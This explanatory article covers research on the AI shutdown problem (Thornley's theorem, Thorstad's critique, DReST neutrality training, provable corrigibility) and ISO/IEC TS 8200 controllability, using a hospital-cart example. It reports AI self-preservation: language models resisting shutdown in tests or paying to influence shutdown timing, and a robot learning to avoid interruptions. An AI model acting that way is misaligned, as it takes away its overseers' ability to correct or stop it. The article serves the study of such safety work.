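In 2024 the philosopher Elliott Thornley asked which preferences would make a planning agent leave its off switch alone. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates and criticises his argument. In this argument, the agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Its choice affects only the probability that the button is pressed.

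Thornley makes six assumptions. Five are standard in decision theory:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
- If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- It prefers a higher chance of the better outcome.
- It is indifferent between gambles that differ only by swapping parts it is indifferent between.
- It plans ahead by predicting its own later choices.

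The sixth is that the agent does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button and cares only about the results.

Under these assumptions, an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will reliably try to get the button pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects after one. Adding an instruction to leave the button alone does not help unless it changes the agent's preferences.

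Thorstad objects that the theorem covers an agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down can change an agent's choice in two ways. It is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, as in the Off-Switch Game, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may also dislike disobeying them. In the second case, Thornley's assumption about tampering fails. Thornley had defended that assumption by arguing that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike tampering. Thorstad answers that such training is needed only if the agent would otherwise tend to ignore requests, which Thornley has not shown.

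Thorstad limits his criticism to shutdowns that would prevent an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He accepts that some current language models resist shutdown in some tests, but finds this too little evidence that AI systems would resist in the catastrophic case. His argument is weaker when an operator wants to stop a machine over a minor fault, because such a request gives the agent weaker evidence of harm.

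Thornley's theorem leaves open how often a trained agent would prefer to keep running. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers an agent in a situation unlike any in its training. Suppose shutting down is best under some set of rewards, and the reward for shutdown is then swapped with the reward for a state the agent can keep revisiting. If the agent gives enough weight to the future, shutting down is no longer best. The swapped rewards also fit the training, because it covered neither state. When there are many states to revisit, most of the rewards that fit the training therefore favour avoiding shutdown.

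The conclusion depends on treating all those rewards as equally likely, which Thorstad disputes. He argues that current AI models carry lessons over to new cases, just as a person who has learned not to steal does not need separate training about stealing an albino snake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what most rearrangements of an agent's values would favour reveals little about what the agent will do with the values it has.

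### Training agents to be neutral about shutdown

Thornley's theorem applies to agents that have a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed, so he proposed training agents that have no such preference. These agents would have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is everything an agent does until it shuts down. A POST agent prefers three coins to two if both trajectories are the same length, but has no preference between two coins in a short trajectory and three in a long one. An earlier version was called the Incomplete Preferences Proposal because the agent does not rank some pairs of outcomes. If an agent were indifferent between a short and a long trajectory, an extra coin in one would make it prefer that one, but a POST agent would still have no preference.

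Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) turned this into a training method in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. Their reward function, DReST, groups several rounds together and cuts the reward each time the agent repeats a trajectory length within a group. The agent cannot tell which round it is in, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to pick a length at random and then collect as much reward as possible in that time.

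They measured neutrality and usefulness separately. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choices of how long to run before shutdown, which is higher the more evenly it spreads those choices. With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent picks each half the time and about 0.47 if it picks one of them 90% of the time. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in the same number of steps, averaged over the lengths it chooses. In the first experiments, simple agents learned to score well on both measures in small grids, where they collected coins and pressed buttons that delayed shutdown.

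*Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to neural-network agents and to language models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On a test set, the grid agents scored higher on usefulness than conventionally trained ones, by 11% with the PPO training algorithm and by 17% with A2C. The language models became highly neutral while staying close to the maximum on usefulness.

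*Towards shutdownable agents* also reports a test of the language models in a setting outside their training, where a model could pay a cost to influence when shutdown happened. According to the paper's summary, DReST lowered the share of answers in which the model paid by 5 to 20 percentage points in all four models, compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and by 17 to 27 points when influencing shutdown brought little benefit. This is the most relevant result for shutdown, because a neutral agent should not pay to change its stopping time.

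Thorstad mainly objects to the usefulness measure. Suppose the best short trajectory yields one coin and the best long one yields two. A conventional agent always takes the long one. A neutral agent takes each half the time and averages 1.5 coins, yet both agents score the maximum on usefulness because they collect as many coins as possible in the time they have. If the long trajectory yields 100 coins, the neutral agent still takes it only half the time. The gains of 11% and 17% therefore do not mean that the neutral agents collected more coins in total. Thorstad calls the lost performance a safety tax, and doubts that it is justified while the evidence for catastrophic resistance remains thin.

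Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. The loss is also hard to avoid under Thornley's theorem, because an agent that values extra time for the coins it brings has a reason to prevent shutdown. The loss matters less for tasks of fixed length, where the agent cannot gain extra time.

### Formal guarantees

Other recent proposals keep the machine's deference to people but rank it above everything else. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game, in which a machine works for a person whose wishes it has to learn. Each act carries a shutdown instruction along with its ordinary content, and when the person has ordered a shutdown, blocking it must always be the worse choice. On a non-Archimedean utility scale, no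 amount of a lesser good can make up for the loss of a greater one, so a designer can ensure that no gain from the task outweighs obeying a shutdown order.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) also gives safety priority over the task. The agent's objective consists of several separately learned parts ("heads") instead of a single reward. One theorem proves that the agent is corrigible in a single round of the Off-Switch Game with private information. Another covers agents that act over many rounds and create new agents, the case in which utility indifference failed. It shows that, even with small errors in learning and planning, the agent has a limited probability of violating any safety requirement and still brings people a net benefit.

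Soares and colleagues had warned against telling an agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour at all costs, because it might use a lot of resources repeatedly checking that it could still be shut down. Nayebi's requirement of net benefit addresses part of that worry. The larger difficulty, which Nayebi acknowledges, is learning the heads accurately. The guarantee assumes small errors in the heads, so it depends on training data that covers the situations the agent will meet and on tests that can detect those errors. If a head has learned to value shutdown correctly only in familiar situations, the bound may not hold in an unfamiliar one.

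## 2020 to 2024: how ISO/IEC defines a controllable AI system

ISO and IEC developed their definition of controllability in three documents published between 2020 and 2024. The definition does not mention a system's goals, so it does not cover the resistance to correction that corrigibility researchers study.

### From taking over to intervening

The earliest document, TR 24028, is a 2020 report on trustworthiness. It presents controllability as a property that helps people trust an AI system, and says a developer can achieve it by giving an operator a way to take over control. The report never defines the term, as ISO/IEC later noted in TS 8200. Taking over is also only one way to intervene. For example, a nurse can press the stop button on a delivery robot without taking over the steering.

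*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989), published in July 2022, defines controllability as the property that lets an outside agent intervene. It groups controllability with other aspects of trustworthiness, such as robustness, reliability and explainability. TS 8200 builds a technical model on this definition.

Work on TS 8200 had begun in 2021, while 22989 was still a draft. TS 8200 kept the proposal's scope almost word for word but weakened the explanation around it. In the proposal, ISO/IEC recommended that a transfer of control be easy to carry out and stated that its effectiveness "needs to be tested". In the published introduction, a transfer is "ideally" quick and cheap, and its effectiveness "can be tested". In ISO drafting, "can" expresses only a possibility. The change may be mostly a matter of form, because ISO keeps requirements out of introductions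 and TS 8200 has a separate clause for them.

The text also widened to cover people other than users. The proposal mentioned only the safety of "end-users". A draft from late 2023 referred to risks to "users and other persons" but still described controllability as supporting safety "for users", as the marked-up copy from ISO/IEC shows. The published version has "users and other persons" in both places. Someone like the Dallas deputy constable, who had to deal with a car he was not using, falls under "other persons".

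In mid-2026, TS 8200 was still current and ISO/IEC was reviewing 22989. TS 8200 cites the 2022 edition of 22989 by date, so only that edition applies. A new definition of controllability in 22989 would therefore not change TS 8200 until the committee revised TS 8200 itself.

### Levels of automation

The terminology standard also ranks systems by how much they do without outside help. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* lists the six levels, and a battery-powered cart that carries meals and medicines around a hospital can illustrate each one.

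| Level in ISO/IEC 22989 | What it means | A hospital cart at this level |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | The operator controls everything. | A porter drives the cart with a joystick. |
| Assistance | The system helps the operator. | The motor adds force when the porter pushes. |
| Partial automation | Some sub-functions run by themselves, but an external agent stays in control. | The cart keeps its distance from the walls while the porter sets the route and speed. |
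| Conditional automation | The system keeps up a specific task, with an external agent ready to take over. | The cart drives along corridors while a porter stands by. |
| High automation | The system performs parts of its mission without external intervention. | The cart travels between wards alone, but a porter takes it across the yard. |
| Full automation | The system can perform its entire mission without external intervention. | The cart collects, delivers and returns by itself. |

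The names of the automation levels in ISO/IEC 22989 resemble those in ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which ranks road vehicles from level 0, no driving automation, to level 5, full driving automation. The ISO/SAE levels cover only driving, while those in 22989 apply to any automated system.

A system's level of automation can depend on who supervises it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) gives the example of a system that gets continuous help from a rule-based program and needs a person only when a failure occurs. The system is at the assistance level with respect to the program but at the conditional automation level with respect to the person. A label such as "conditional automation" is therefore not very informative unless it also specifies the supervisor.

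None of the six levels meets ISO/IEC's definition of autonomy. *Autonomous systems*, a page by the German digital transformation research institute bidt, quotes the definition in 22989, under which an autonomous system can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A cart that delivers meals all day with nobody watching is still "heteronomous", ISO/IEC's term for a system operating under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight. It would be autonomous if it could switch on its own from delivering meals to patrolling the car park.

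EU law uses "autonomous" differently. Under the 2023 machinery regulation, mobile machinery is autonomous if it has a mode in which its essential safety functions work without an operator's permanent involvement. bidt objects that, under this definition, a machine would stop being autonomous as soon as one of those functions failed, although it would be more natural to call it unsafe. The same hospital cart could be autonomous under the regulation and only automated under ISO/IEC 22989.

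ISO/IEC's definition of an AI system also assumes that people set the system's objectives. A system that could replace those objectives would fit the definition poorly and would be closer to the agents that corrigibility researchers worry about. TS 8200 treats controllability as important at every level of automation, because an external agent may have to prevent unwanted outcomes even when the system normally works alone.

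### Other meanings of "control"

Several related ISO/IEC documents use "control" in other ways, and ISO/IEC TS 8200 compares some of them. In ISO/IEC 23894, which covers risk management, control is an organisation's ability to influence or restrict activities that it has identified as sources of risk. A hospital rule that only trained porters may load the cart is a control in this sense, but it doesn't let anyone stop the cart.

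ISO/IEC's *Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) uses "control" in two senses. Controlling risk is the management activity of repeatedly assessing and reducing it. Controlling equipment means steering a machine or having one machine steer another. Only the second sense matches TS 8200.

The concept most similar to controllability in TS 8200 is "user controllability" in ISO/IEC 25059, a quality model for AI systems that treats user controllability as part of usability. ISO/IEC 25059 emphasizes the interface through which a user exercises control, whereas TS 8200 deals more with the functions behind it. A stop function that works perfectly but can only be reached through five menus would satisfy TS 8200 better than ISO/IEC 25059.

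*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that existing descriptions of controllability do not tell designers enough about how people and AI should interact. One description equates controllability with directing an interaction throughout. That suits a word processor, but people use AI largely to reduce their own work. The paper therefore argues that users should be able to intervene without having to monitor the system in detail or correct it routinely. Occasional intervention can also help users test the system and learn how far to trust it.

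TS 8200 takes its definition of the verb "control" from an existing vocabulary of systems and software engineering. To control is to monitor a system's output, compare it with the expected output and take corrective action when the two differ. This is a closed loop, in which results influence the next command, as when an air conditioner compares the room temperature with its setting. A television operated by remote control is an open-loop system because its output does not feed back into its input. ISO/IEC do not treat the two kinds separately. A person who watches the screen and presses another button closes the loop from outside.

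### Two conditions and two systems

ISO/IEC set two conditions for achieving controllability:

1. The system can show its states to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
2. The system can accept and execute the controller's instructions, and these cause it to change state.

The pair resembles Kalman's observability and controllability but is less demanding. Kalman's test for complete controllability covers every state a plant might be in. Under TS 8200, designers choose a limited set of target states that stakeholders find acceptable, and the system only needs to be able to reach those.

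A controller can observe the system by calling a function that returns a value, receiving signals that the system sends out, or watching the system's physical behaviour. A dispatcher might query the cart's battery level or receive its position every second, while a nurse sees it standing in the corridor. Because physical behaviour counts, the first condition is easy to satisfy in part, but a nurse who sees a stationary cart cannot tell whether it is about to move.

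ISO/IEC define control as coming from an external agent, so an AI system does not control itself. They therefore regard a controllable AI system as a system of systems, in which one part does the AI work and another provides controllability. The second part counts as the external agent even if both sit in the same casing. So a small program that brakes the cart whenever it exceeds a speed limit is a controller.

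The division between the AI and its controller is clear in a cart whose neural network recognises obstacles while a separate circuit works the brake. It is much less clear in a language model that receives its task and its instruction to stop through the same text input, because the same network processes both. The definition sets no minimum separation between the two, so a designer could call one software module the AI and another the controller even if a single fault, or a single goal of the kind corrigibility researchers study, would affect both.

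### What counts as a state

A state in TS 8200 is a stage or phase of a system's operation, represented by internal parameters and observable characteristics. Those parameters often vary continuously. A cart may move at any speed from zero to 1.5 metres per second, for example, but its designer may need only "stationary", "slow" and "full speed". ISO/IEC describe this as mapping a continuous space of parameters to a discrete set of states, and they make four recommendations about the result:

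- Each state should mean something for the system's purpose.
- It should last long enough for people to test it and act on it.
- Qualified people should be able to observe it, for example through logs or by pausing the program.
- A defined set of operations should be able to bring the system into it.

The last of these allows a tester to put the system into a state deliberately, without waiting for it to occur.

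Designers should also consider stability, the degree to which a system's parameters and observable characteristics stay the same over a set period, within a tolerance the designers choose. ISO/IEC consider stability important where a human controls the system to prevent hazards. For example, someone who reads "stationary" on a screen and walks over to unload the cart relies on it not to move.

TS 8200 classifies a system's states as safe or unsafe and, separately, by whether the system operates as specified. A safe state "does not have or lead to unwanted consequences or loss of control". Every other state is unsafe, including any state whose safety is uncertain.

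The two classifications are independent, so a system can fail without entering an unsafe state, or be in one while working exactly as specified. ISO/IEC illustrate the first case with an AI system that evaluates loan applications. If it wrongly predicts that an applicant will not repay and blocks the loan, it has failed, but according to ISO/IEC it has not necessarily entered an unsafe state.

The example fits the definition only if nobody counts the refusal as an unwanted consequence. The applicant probably would, and the introduction to TS 8200 mentions risks to other persons. Whether a state is safe therefore depends on whose unwanted consequences the designer includes. The definition is also hard to apply literally because it rules out states that "lead to" unwanted consequences. A moving cart might hit someone, so hardly any moving state would be safe. Designers have to decide how likely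 or direct the consequence must be, because the definition gives no threshold.

### States nobody has listed

Designers can check whether they have listed all of a system's states, but ISO/IEC acknowledge that "unidentified states can always exist", particularly in systems that use deep learning. These systems learn their behaviour from examples, and nobody can determine all their possible outputs in advance.

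This weakens the model where people need it most. ISO/IEC recommend controllability for systems whose techniques cannot provide full explanations or verifiable behaviour, in the hope that someone can intervene even without understanding why the system acts as it does. But the same opacity prevents designers from listing all the system's states, so they cannot plan transitions out of the missing ones.

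Designers can reduce the problem by defining states through what they can measure from outside. A cart always has a location and a speed, whatever its neural network computes, so a list of states based on these can cover every case. However, these states hide internal differences. Two carts may both be "travelling" although one has recognised the child ahead and the other has classified her as a shadow. This remedy is also harder to use for software that produces text or computer code, which has no obvious equivalent of speed or location.

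### How a state changes

A transition takes a system from one state to another, or back to the same one. ISO/IEC describes three ways to cause one. A controller can use an operation that the system provides, as when a dispatcher orders the cart to stop. The system can change state by itself when a defined condition holds, as when the cart returns to its charger because its battery is low. An outside event can also force the change, as when a passing trolley knocks the cart off its route.

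The conditions may be sufficient, meaning they cause the transition by themselves, or necessary, meaning they must hold before the transition can happen but do not cause it. If the cart's brakes engage whenever someone presses the stop button, pressing it is a sufficient condition for braking. If the cart may enter a lift only when the doors are open, the open doors are a necessary condition, but the cart may still stay outside when they are open.

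Once triggered, a transition has up to two parts. In the launching part, the system carries out internal operations, such as calling functions or allocating memory. For example, when a deep learning model finishes training, the system may move from "training" to "saving the model" by reserving disk space and starting to write. The launching part can be too brief to record.

The second part is adaptation, which occurs only when the transition changes the system's surroundings and those surroundings react. In ISO/IEC's example, an AI-based vehicle accelerates from low to high speed. Air resistance and stability change, so the vehicle's subsystems adjust their settings until it settles at the new speed. During adaptation the system is unstable, and an observer may find it in neither the old state nor the new one.

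If a transition fails, configured operations such as a reset can return the system to its original state, where it can try again or stay. ISO/IEC also define a "transaction" as a group of operations with properties that include atomicity, meaning that either all of them take effect or none do. In a bank transfer, for example, if the second account cannot receive the money, the first account keeps it.

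Machines can rarely undo their physical actions completely. ISO/IEC warn that some side effects are irreversible, especially in manufacturing and materials processing. For example, returning a furnace controller to its earlier setting does not repair the metal it overheated.

Returning to the original state after a failed transition can also be unsafe, because controllers often intervene when that state is dangerous. A designer may then need a different fallback state (the state a system goes to when a transition fails), as with the minimum risk manoeuvre in UN Regulation 157.

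### Control points, spans and loss of control

A controller acts on a system through control points, the parts of the system's interface where someone or something can apply a control. They include switches, software functions and signal receivers. A span of control is the subset of control points that serves a specific purpose, so a controller may be able to control the system for one purpose but not another.

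In Dallas, for example, the deputy had a control point for keeping the Waymo car stationary but none for moving it until the company's staff authorised manual mode.

Some control points are designed for intervention, such as an emergency stop. ISO/IEC also allow controllers to intervene through ordinary functions that were not designed for that purpose. For example, a nurse who cannot find the stop button on an automated cart might halt it by stepping in front of its sensors.

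For control to be effective, ISO/IEC require at least that the controller uses the correct span and that the control works as intended. The controller must also act when the system can be controlled for the intended purpose with acceptable side effects.

The worst case is the out of control state, an unsafe state in which a system cannot listen for or execute feasible control instructions. Its causes include lost communication, insufficient resources, security problems and "system defection", which presumably means a defect. Only feasible instructions count, so a cart is not out of control merely because it cannot obey an order to climb stairs.

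The definition covers machines that cannot carry out an instruction. It is less clear whether it covers one that receives the instruction and could carry it out, but does something else because of its goal. Such a system would still fail the second condition for controllability, but a designer who looked only for the listed causes might find the radio and brake working and see no sign of a problem.

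### A hospital cart as a finite state machine

TS 8200 defines a finite state machine as a computational model with a finite number of states and transitions between them. Applying this model to a single machine makes it easier to see how stopping differs from safety.

Suppose a hospital has a fully automated cart, 1.2 metres long, that uses the lifts to take meals and medicines to the wards. A neural network recognises people and obstacles, and a separate unit monitors the wheels, position, buttons and radio and can apply the brake. Together they form one robot under 22989, since ISO/IEC include the control system in their definition of a robot. The cart has four control points:

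- a red stop button, which anyone may press and which stops the cart at once
- a key switch that releases the brake so that someone can push the cart
- a "hold" command on the dispatcher's screen, which stops the cart
- a "move" command on the same screen, which sends the cart to a chosen place

The span for stopping the cart consists of the red button and the hold command. The span for moving a stopped cart consists of the key switch and the move command. A nurse without a key can stop the cart but cannot move it.

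The designer lists these states, among others:

| State | What the cart is doing | Safe? | As specified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling | It drives along a corridor. | Yes | Yes |
| Waiting | It stands at a marked spot beside the lift. | Yes | Yes |
| Missed lift | It stays at the spot although the lift has come, because its camera did not detect the open doors. | Yes | No |
| Entering | It crosses the threshold of the lift. | Only if it can finish | Yes |
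| Riding | It stands inside the moving lift. | Yes | Yes |
| Halted clear | It stands with the brake on where people can get past. | Yes | Yes |
| Halted in doorway | It stands with the brake on between the lift doors. | No | Yes |
| Out of control | It keeps driving and responds to no button or command. | No | No |

The Greek letter δ (delta) stands for the rule that gives the next state for each combination of current state and trigger:

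```
next state = δ(current state, trigger)

δ(waiting, doors open and lift empty)  = entering
δ(entering, rear wheels inside)        = riding
δ(travelling, red button)              = halted clear
δ(entering, red button)                = halted in doorway
```

The last two lines have the same trigger but different results. Suppose a nurse presses the red button because a visitor's bag has caught on the cart as it enters the lift. The cart stops half inside. She was right to press the button, and the cart did what its designers specified. But the doors cannot close, so a patient who needs the lift for an urgent transfer has to wait. Because the stopped state has this unwanted consequence, it is unsafe by ISO/IEC's definition. The cart needs a second transition to reach a safe state, and the nurse has no control point to trigger it.

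The designer must also make this state visible to others, and the state has to include the cart's location. The cart's speed is zero whether it stands in the doorway or against a wall. If the dispatcher's screen showed only "stopped", the dispatcher couldn't tell a harmless state from an urgent one and would have no reason to send anyone.

Relying on the dispatcher to prevent the problem would not work either. At 0.4 metres per second, the cart needs about three and a half seconds to clear a threshold 20 centimetres deep, which is hardly long enough for someone to notice and choose a command. A better design prevents the cart from starting to cross unless it can finish. The first line of the rule already sets one necessary condition, that the lift is empty, and the designer could add a signal from the lift confirming that it will hold its doors.

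If the dispatcher sends the hold command during a crossing, the cart could finish entering and then stop. The red button cannot work this way, because someone's foot may be under a wheel. After an emergency stop, the cart also may not drive out of the doorway by itself, because ISO 13850 requires the stop to hold until someone deliberately resets it. People on the ward therefore need a way to move the cart, and the simplest is to give them the key.

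Suppose the dispatcher has the stop reset and sends the move command, but the bag still blocks the wheels. The transition fails and the cart reverts to its original state, blocking the doorway. Retrying may fail again. On a level floor, a more useful fallback is to release the brake so that staff can push the cart, but on a ramp a loaded cart could roll away. Some side effects will remain whichever fallback the designer chooses. For example, a long wait may spoil medicine that must stay cold, which no command can reverse.

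A lift's metal walls can block radio signals, so the cart may lose contact with the dispatcher on every ride. The cart is still under control, because someone in the lift can press the red button and the cart will execute that instruction. If the dispatcher's radio command were the only control, each ride without contact would meet the definition of an out of control state, and "riding" would have to move to the unsafe column even though nothing bad had happened.

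The neural network may still produce behaviour that is missing from the table. It might intermittently classify a reflection in the lift's steel wall as a person, making the cart jerk back and forth across the threshold. At each instant the cart would be in a listed state, "entering" or "halted in doorway", but the back-and-forth movement would match neither. The designer can add a timer that applies the brake and calls a porter whenever the cart has spent more than ten seconds in the doorway. The timer would work without anyone knowing what the network had detected, but someone would first have to anticipate that the doorway could be a problem.

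## Handing over control under ISO/IEC TS 8200, and testing that it works

The nurse who stopped the hospital cart in the lift doorway had no control point for moving it, so someone with a key or a command screen had to take over. TS 8200 calls this a transfer of control, which ISO/IEC define as the process of changing the controller that performs a control over a system.

### What passes from one controller to another

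A transfer of control consists of disengagement, in which a controller releases a set of control points, and engagement, in which a controller takes over a set. Engagement can also include confirmation that control has passed to that controller.

Transferring control of a system does not itself apply any control to it. If one porter gives another the key that releases a cart's brake, control has passed between them even though the cart has not moved. A system should therefore behave the same way just before and just after a handover. If a remote operator takes over a moving cart with the joystick pushed fully forward and the cart leaps ahead, it has received a command along with the transfer. Process engineers use the term "bumpless transfer" for a switch between automatic and manual control that avoids such a jump.

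The definitions don't specify whether the old controller gives up control before or after the new one takes it. If the old controller gives up control first, nobody controls the system in between. If the new controller takes control first, both can briefly send commands. A gap does little harm while a cart stands against a wall, and an overlap does little harm if one controller has priority. A designer can avoid the gap by having the old controller keep its control points until the new one has confirmed. Under UN Regulation 157, the car similarly keeps driving while it waits for the driver. But a confirmation proves only that someone accepted control, and an operator can press "accept" before understanding what the cart is doing.

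It is less obvious who gives up control when a machine has been driving itself. The ISO/IEC proposal for the specification described a transfer between "an AI system and a human or another external agent". The published introduction lacks that sentence, perhaps because it conflicts with the rule that an AI system does not control itself and so has no control to give away. In the published model, the party that disengages would be the part of the machine that provides controllability, such as the cart's braking and monitoring unit, which counts as an external agent. The introduction still describes interruption and uncertainty on the side of "the AI system", so it still partly treats the AI system as a party to the transfer. A designer has to settle the matter by recording which unit holds each control point before the handover.

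### Eight metres from a junction

A calculation shows why the timing matters. All its numbers are illustrative.

Suppose the hospital adds remote driving to its cart, with two new control points for steering and speed. The cart detects something it cannot classify at a corridor junction 8 metres ahead and signals a remote operator to take over. The operator needs 7 seconds: 2 to notice the request, 4 to study the camera image and 1 to confirm.

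```
spare time = distance ÷ speed − handover time

at 1.0 m/s:   8 ÷ 1.0 − 7 =  1.0 s
at 1.5 m/s:   8 ÷ 1.5 − 7 = −1.7 s
```

At 1 metre per second, the operator has control one second before the cart reaches the junction. At 1.5 metres per second, the cart arrives after 5.3 seconds, while the operator is still studying the picture, so it must slow down or stop by itself. At about 1.14 metres per second, the operator gains control just as the cart arrives.

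Even the spare second shrinks if the operator decides to stop the cart. Stopping takes a distance of speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration). If the slower cart brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it needs half a metre, which leaves half a second to spare. If a heavy load halves its deceleration, it needs a full metre, which leaves no time to spare.

The faster cart has three ways out:

- It can ask earlier. To allow for both the operator and the brakes, it would have to send the request 11.6 metres before the junction, and its camera may not see that far.
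- It can slow to 1 metre per second as soon as it asks. It then reaches the junction after 7.9 seconds, and the operator is in time.
- It can keep its speed and brake if nobody has confirmed after 4.6 seconds. It comes to rest at the junction about 6.1 seconds after the request, and the operator takes over a stationary cart less than a second later.

The last option makes the automatic stop the normal procedure instead of a backup, because an operator who needs 7 seconds to respond can never do so within 4.6 seconds.

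### Uncertainty on both sides

ISO/IEC recognise that uncertainty during a transfer can exist on both the AI system's side and the external agent's, and they call for careful design to "remove, minimize, or mitigate" it. Clause 6.8 gives the details in less than a page, but only its heading is public. The cart gives an idea of what such a clause would have to deal with.

The cart has no information about whether the operator is at the desk or how long the answer will take. Seven seconds is at best a typical figure. Eriksson and Stanton's slowest driver took 25.7 seconds, during which even the slower cart would travel almost 18 metres past the junction. A designer who uses only the average therefore leaves out the cases that most need a fallback state.

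The operator does not know exactly where the cart is. If the picture arrives half a second late, a cart moving at 1.5 metres per second is 75 centimetres ahead of where it appears.

The radio link between them is a third source of uncertainty. If the operator's confirmation reaches the cart and the on-board unit releases the steering, but the cart's acknowledgement gets lost, the operator is the only controller and does not know it. A message confirming the acknowledgement could get lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem and have proved that no fixed number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree. A designer can therefore reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. The on-board unit could, for example, keep control of the brake throughout and apply it whenever no command has arrived for half a second. The cart would then not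 drive on uncontrolled, even if either side had wrong information about the other.

### What control costs, and what a handover costs

ISO/IEC TS 8200 defines the cost of control as the resources used to control an AI system and the external effects of doing so. Resources include time, space, energy and materials. External effects cover every effect and side effect, such as a change to the environment.

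The cost of control transfer is a separate matter, which has its own clause, 6.10, but no entry among the definitions. According to the introduction, a transfer should ideally stay within reasonable limits of time, space, energy and complexity and interrupt both sides as little as possible. For the cart, the two costs might look like this:

| | Stopping the cart | Handing the cart to the operator |
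|---|---|---|
| Time | The meal arrives late. | The operator spends 7 seconds on it. |
| Space | The cart blocks part of the corridor. | The cart needs at least 7 metres of clear corridor at 1 m/s. |
| Energy | The motor has to set a loaded cart moving again. | The cart sends video and keeps a radio link open. |
| External effects | People walk around it. | Other carts wait for the operator. |

An easy way to take control can cause more disruption than a harder one. Anyone in the corridor can press the red button without a handover, but the cart may get stuck in a lift doorway. Remote driving blocks fewer doorways but takes up a trained person each time.

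Handovers also take longer when one operator looks after more machines. Suppose one operator looks after 20 carts and each requests help six times an hour. That makes 120 requests an hour, which take 14 minutes to handle. If the requests come at random, about 23% of them arrive while the operator is busy with another cart. On average, half of that other handover is still left, so the new cart gets its answer after 10.5 seconds. At 1 metre per second, it reached the junction 2.5 seconds earlier.

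ISO/IEC note that when a transition fails, a retry can take extra time, operations and power. If one handover in 20 fails and a porter then spends four minutes fetching the cart, the failures take up an average of 12 seconds of the porter's time per handover, more than the operator's 7 seconds.

According to the ISO/IEC proposal, the cost of transfer "determines effectiveness of controllability realization". The published introduction says only that stakeholders "can consider" this cost, and its cross-reference points to clause 6.9, on the cost of control, instead of 6.10. The late 2023 draft has the same small error, probably left over from an older numbering. The passage is one of the few that people can read without buying a copy.

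### When the controller is a machine, or one of several

Clause 6.11 covers collaborative control, a term that appears as a heading but has no public definition. The name suggests several controllers acting on one system. The cart already works this way, since the on-board unit can brake while an operator steers and a nurse reaches for the emergency stop button. Under ISO 13850, an emergency stop overrides everything else, but the standard does not settle what happens when a dispatcher sends the cart to one ward while a porter pushes it towards another.

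The definition of a controller allows any of these to be a machine. ISO/IEC TS 8200 shows the controller as a human body in its diagram, with a note that it need not be human, and allows an external agent to develop its control logic through reinforcement learning. Such an agent is itself an AI system, and nobody can fully list its behaviour in advance.

Such a supervisor needs controllability too, since ISO/IEC consider the property important at every level of automation. The public text does not require the chain of supervisors to end with a person, so a cart, a program that watches it and a second program that watches the first could all count as controllable. One good reason for this breadth is that a circuit can brake in milliseconds, faster than any person. But a buyer would be wrong to read "controllable" as "under human control".

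The definition of a controller, an "authorized human or another external agent", also leaves unclear whether the other agent must be authorised. If only humans need authorisation, a program installed by an intruder could meet the definition when it takes over the cart's steering. A careful designer would make every controller prove its identity during engagement, as Waymo's staff may ask an officer to do.

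### What is public about clauses 6.2 to 9

The text of ISO/IEC TS 8200 is free to read only up to the beginning of clause 6.1. After that, only the headings are free.

| Clauses | What their headings cover | First page |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 to 6.4 | process of control, control points, span of control | 11 |
| 6.5 to 6.8 | transfer, engagement, disengagement, uncertainty | 13 |
| 6.9 to 6.11 | cost of control, cost of transfer, collaborative control | 17 |
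| 7 | considerations, requirements, controllability levels | 19 |
| 8 | design and implementation | 22 |
| 9 | verification and validation | 26 |
| Annexes A and B | examples of how to document the results | 30 |

To claim that a product conforms, a company would need the requirements in clause 7.2, which fills about two pages. In ISO documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The free text of clauses 5 and 6 uses "should" and "can" throughout, so any requirements are probably in clause 7.2. The free text also contains no numerical threshold, such as a maximum time for a handover. The clauses outside the free text may contain some, although a specification that covers both loan software and vehicles could hardly set one figure for both.

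Clause 7.2.2 has requirements for continuous learning systems, which go on learning while in use. They are probably treated separately because a test result describes the system only on the day of the test. A cart that updates its neural network every night may recognise an obstacle later than it did last week, and then request a handover too close to the junction. It might also learn from the handovers themselves. Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot learned to stay indoors because interruptions reduced its reward, and a cart rewarded for quick deliveries could similarly learn to request handovers less often.

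Clause 7.3, on controllability levels, is at most a page long, and the number of levels and their criteria are not public. These levels are different from the levels of automation in ISO/IEC 22989 and from the controllability classes in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) explain in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the ISO 26262 classes grade how well a driver can avoid harm by reacting in time, from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or uncontrollable). The classes assume an attentive driver, so they do not apply directly to cars that drive without one. Shinde and colleagues, several of whom work for the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, want to widen the concept to cover the vehicle's own fallback and how predictable it is to people around it. Under such a scheme, the cart's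 automatic stop would count towards its controllability, along with the operator's reaction time.

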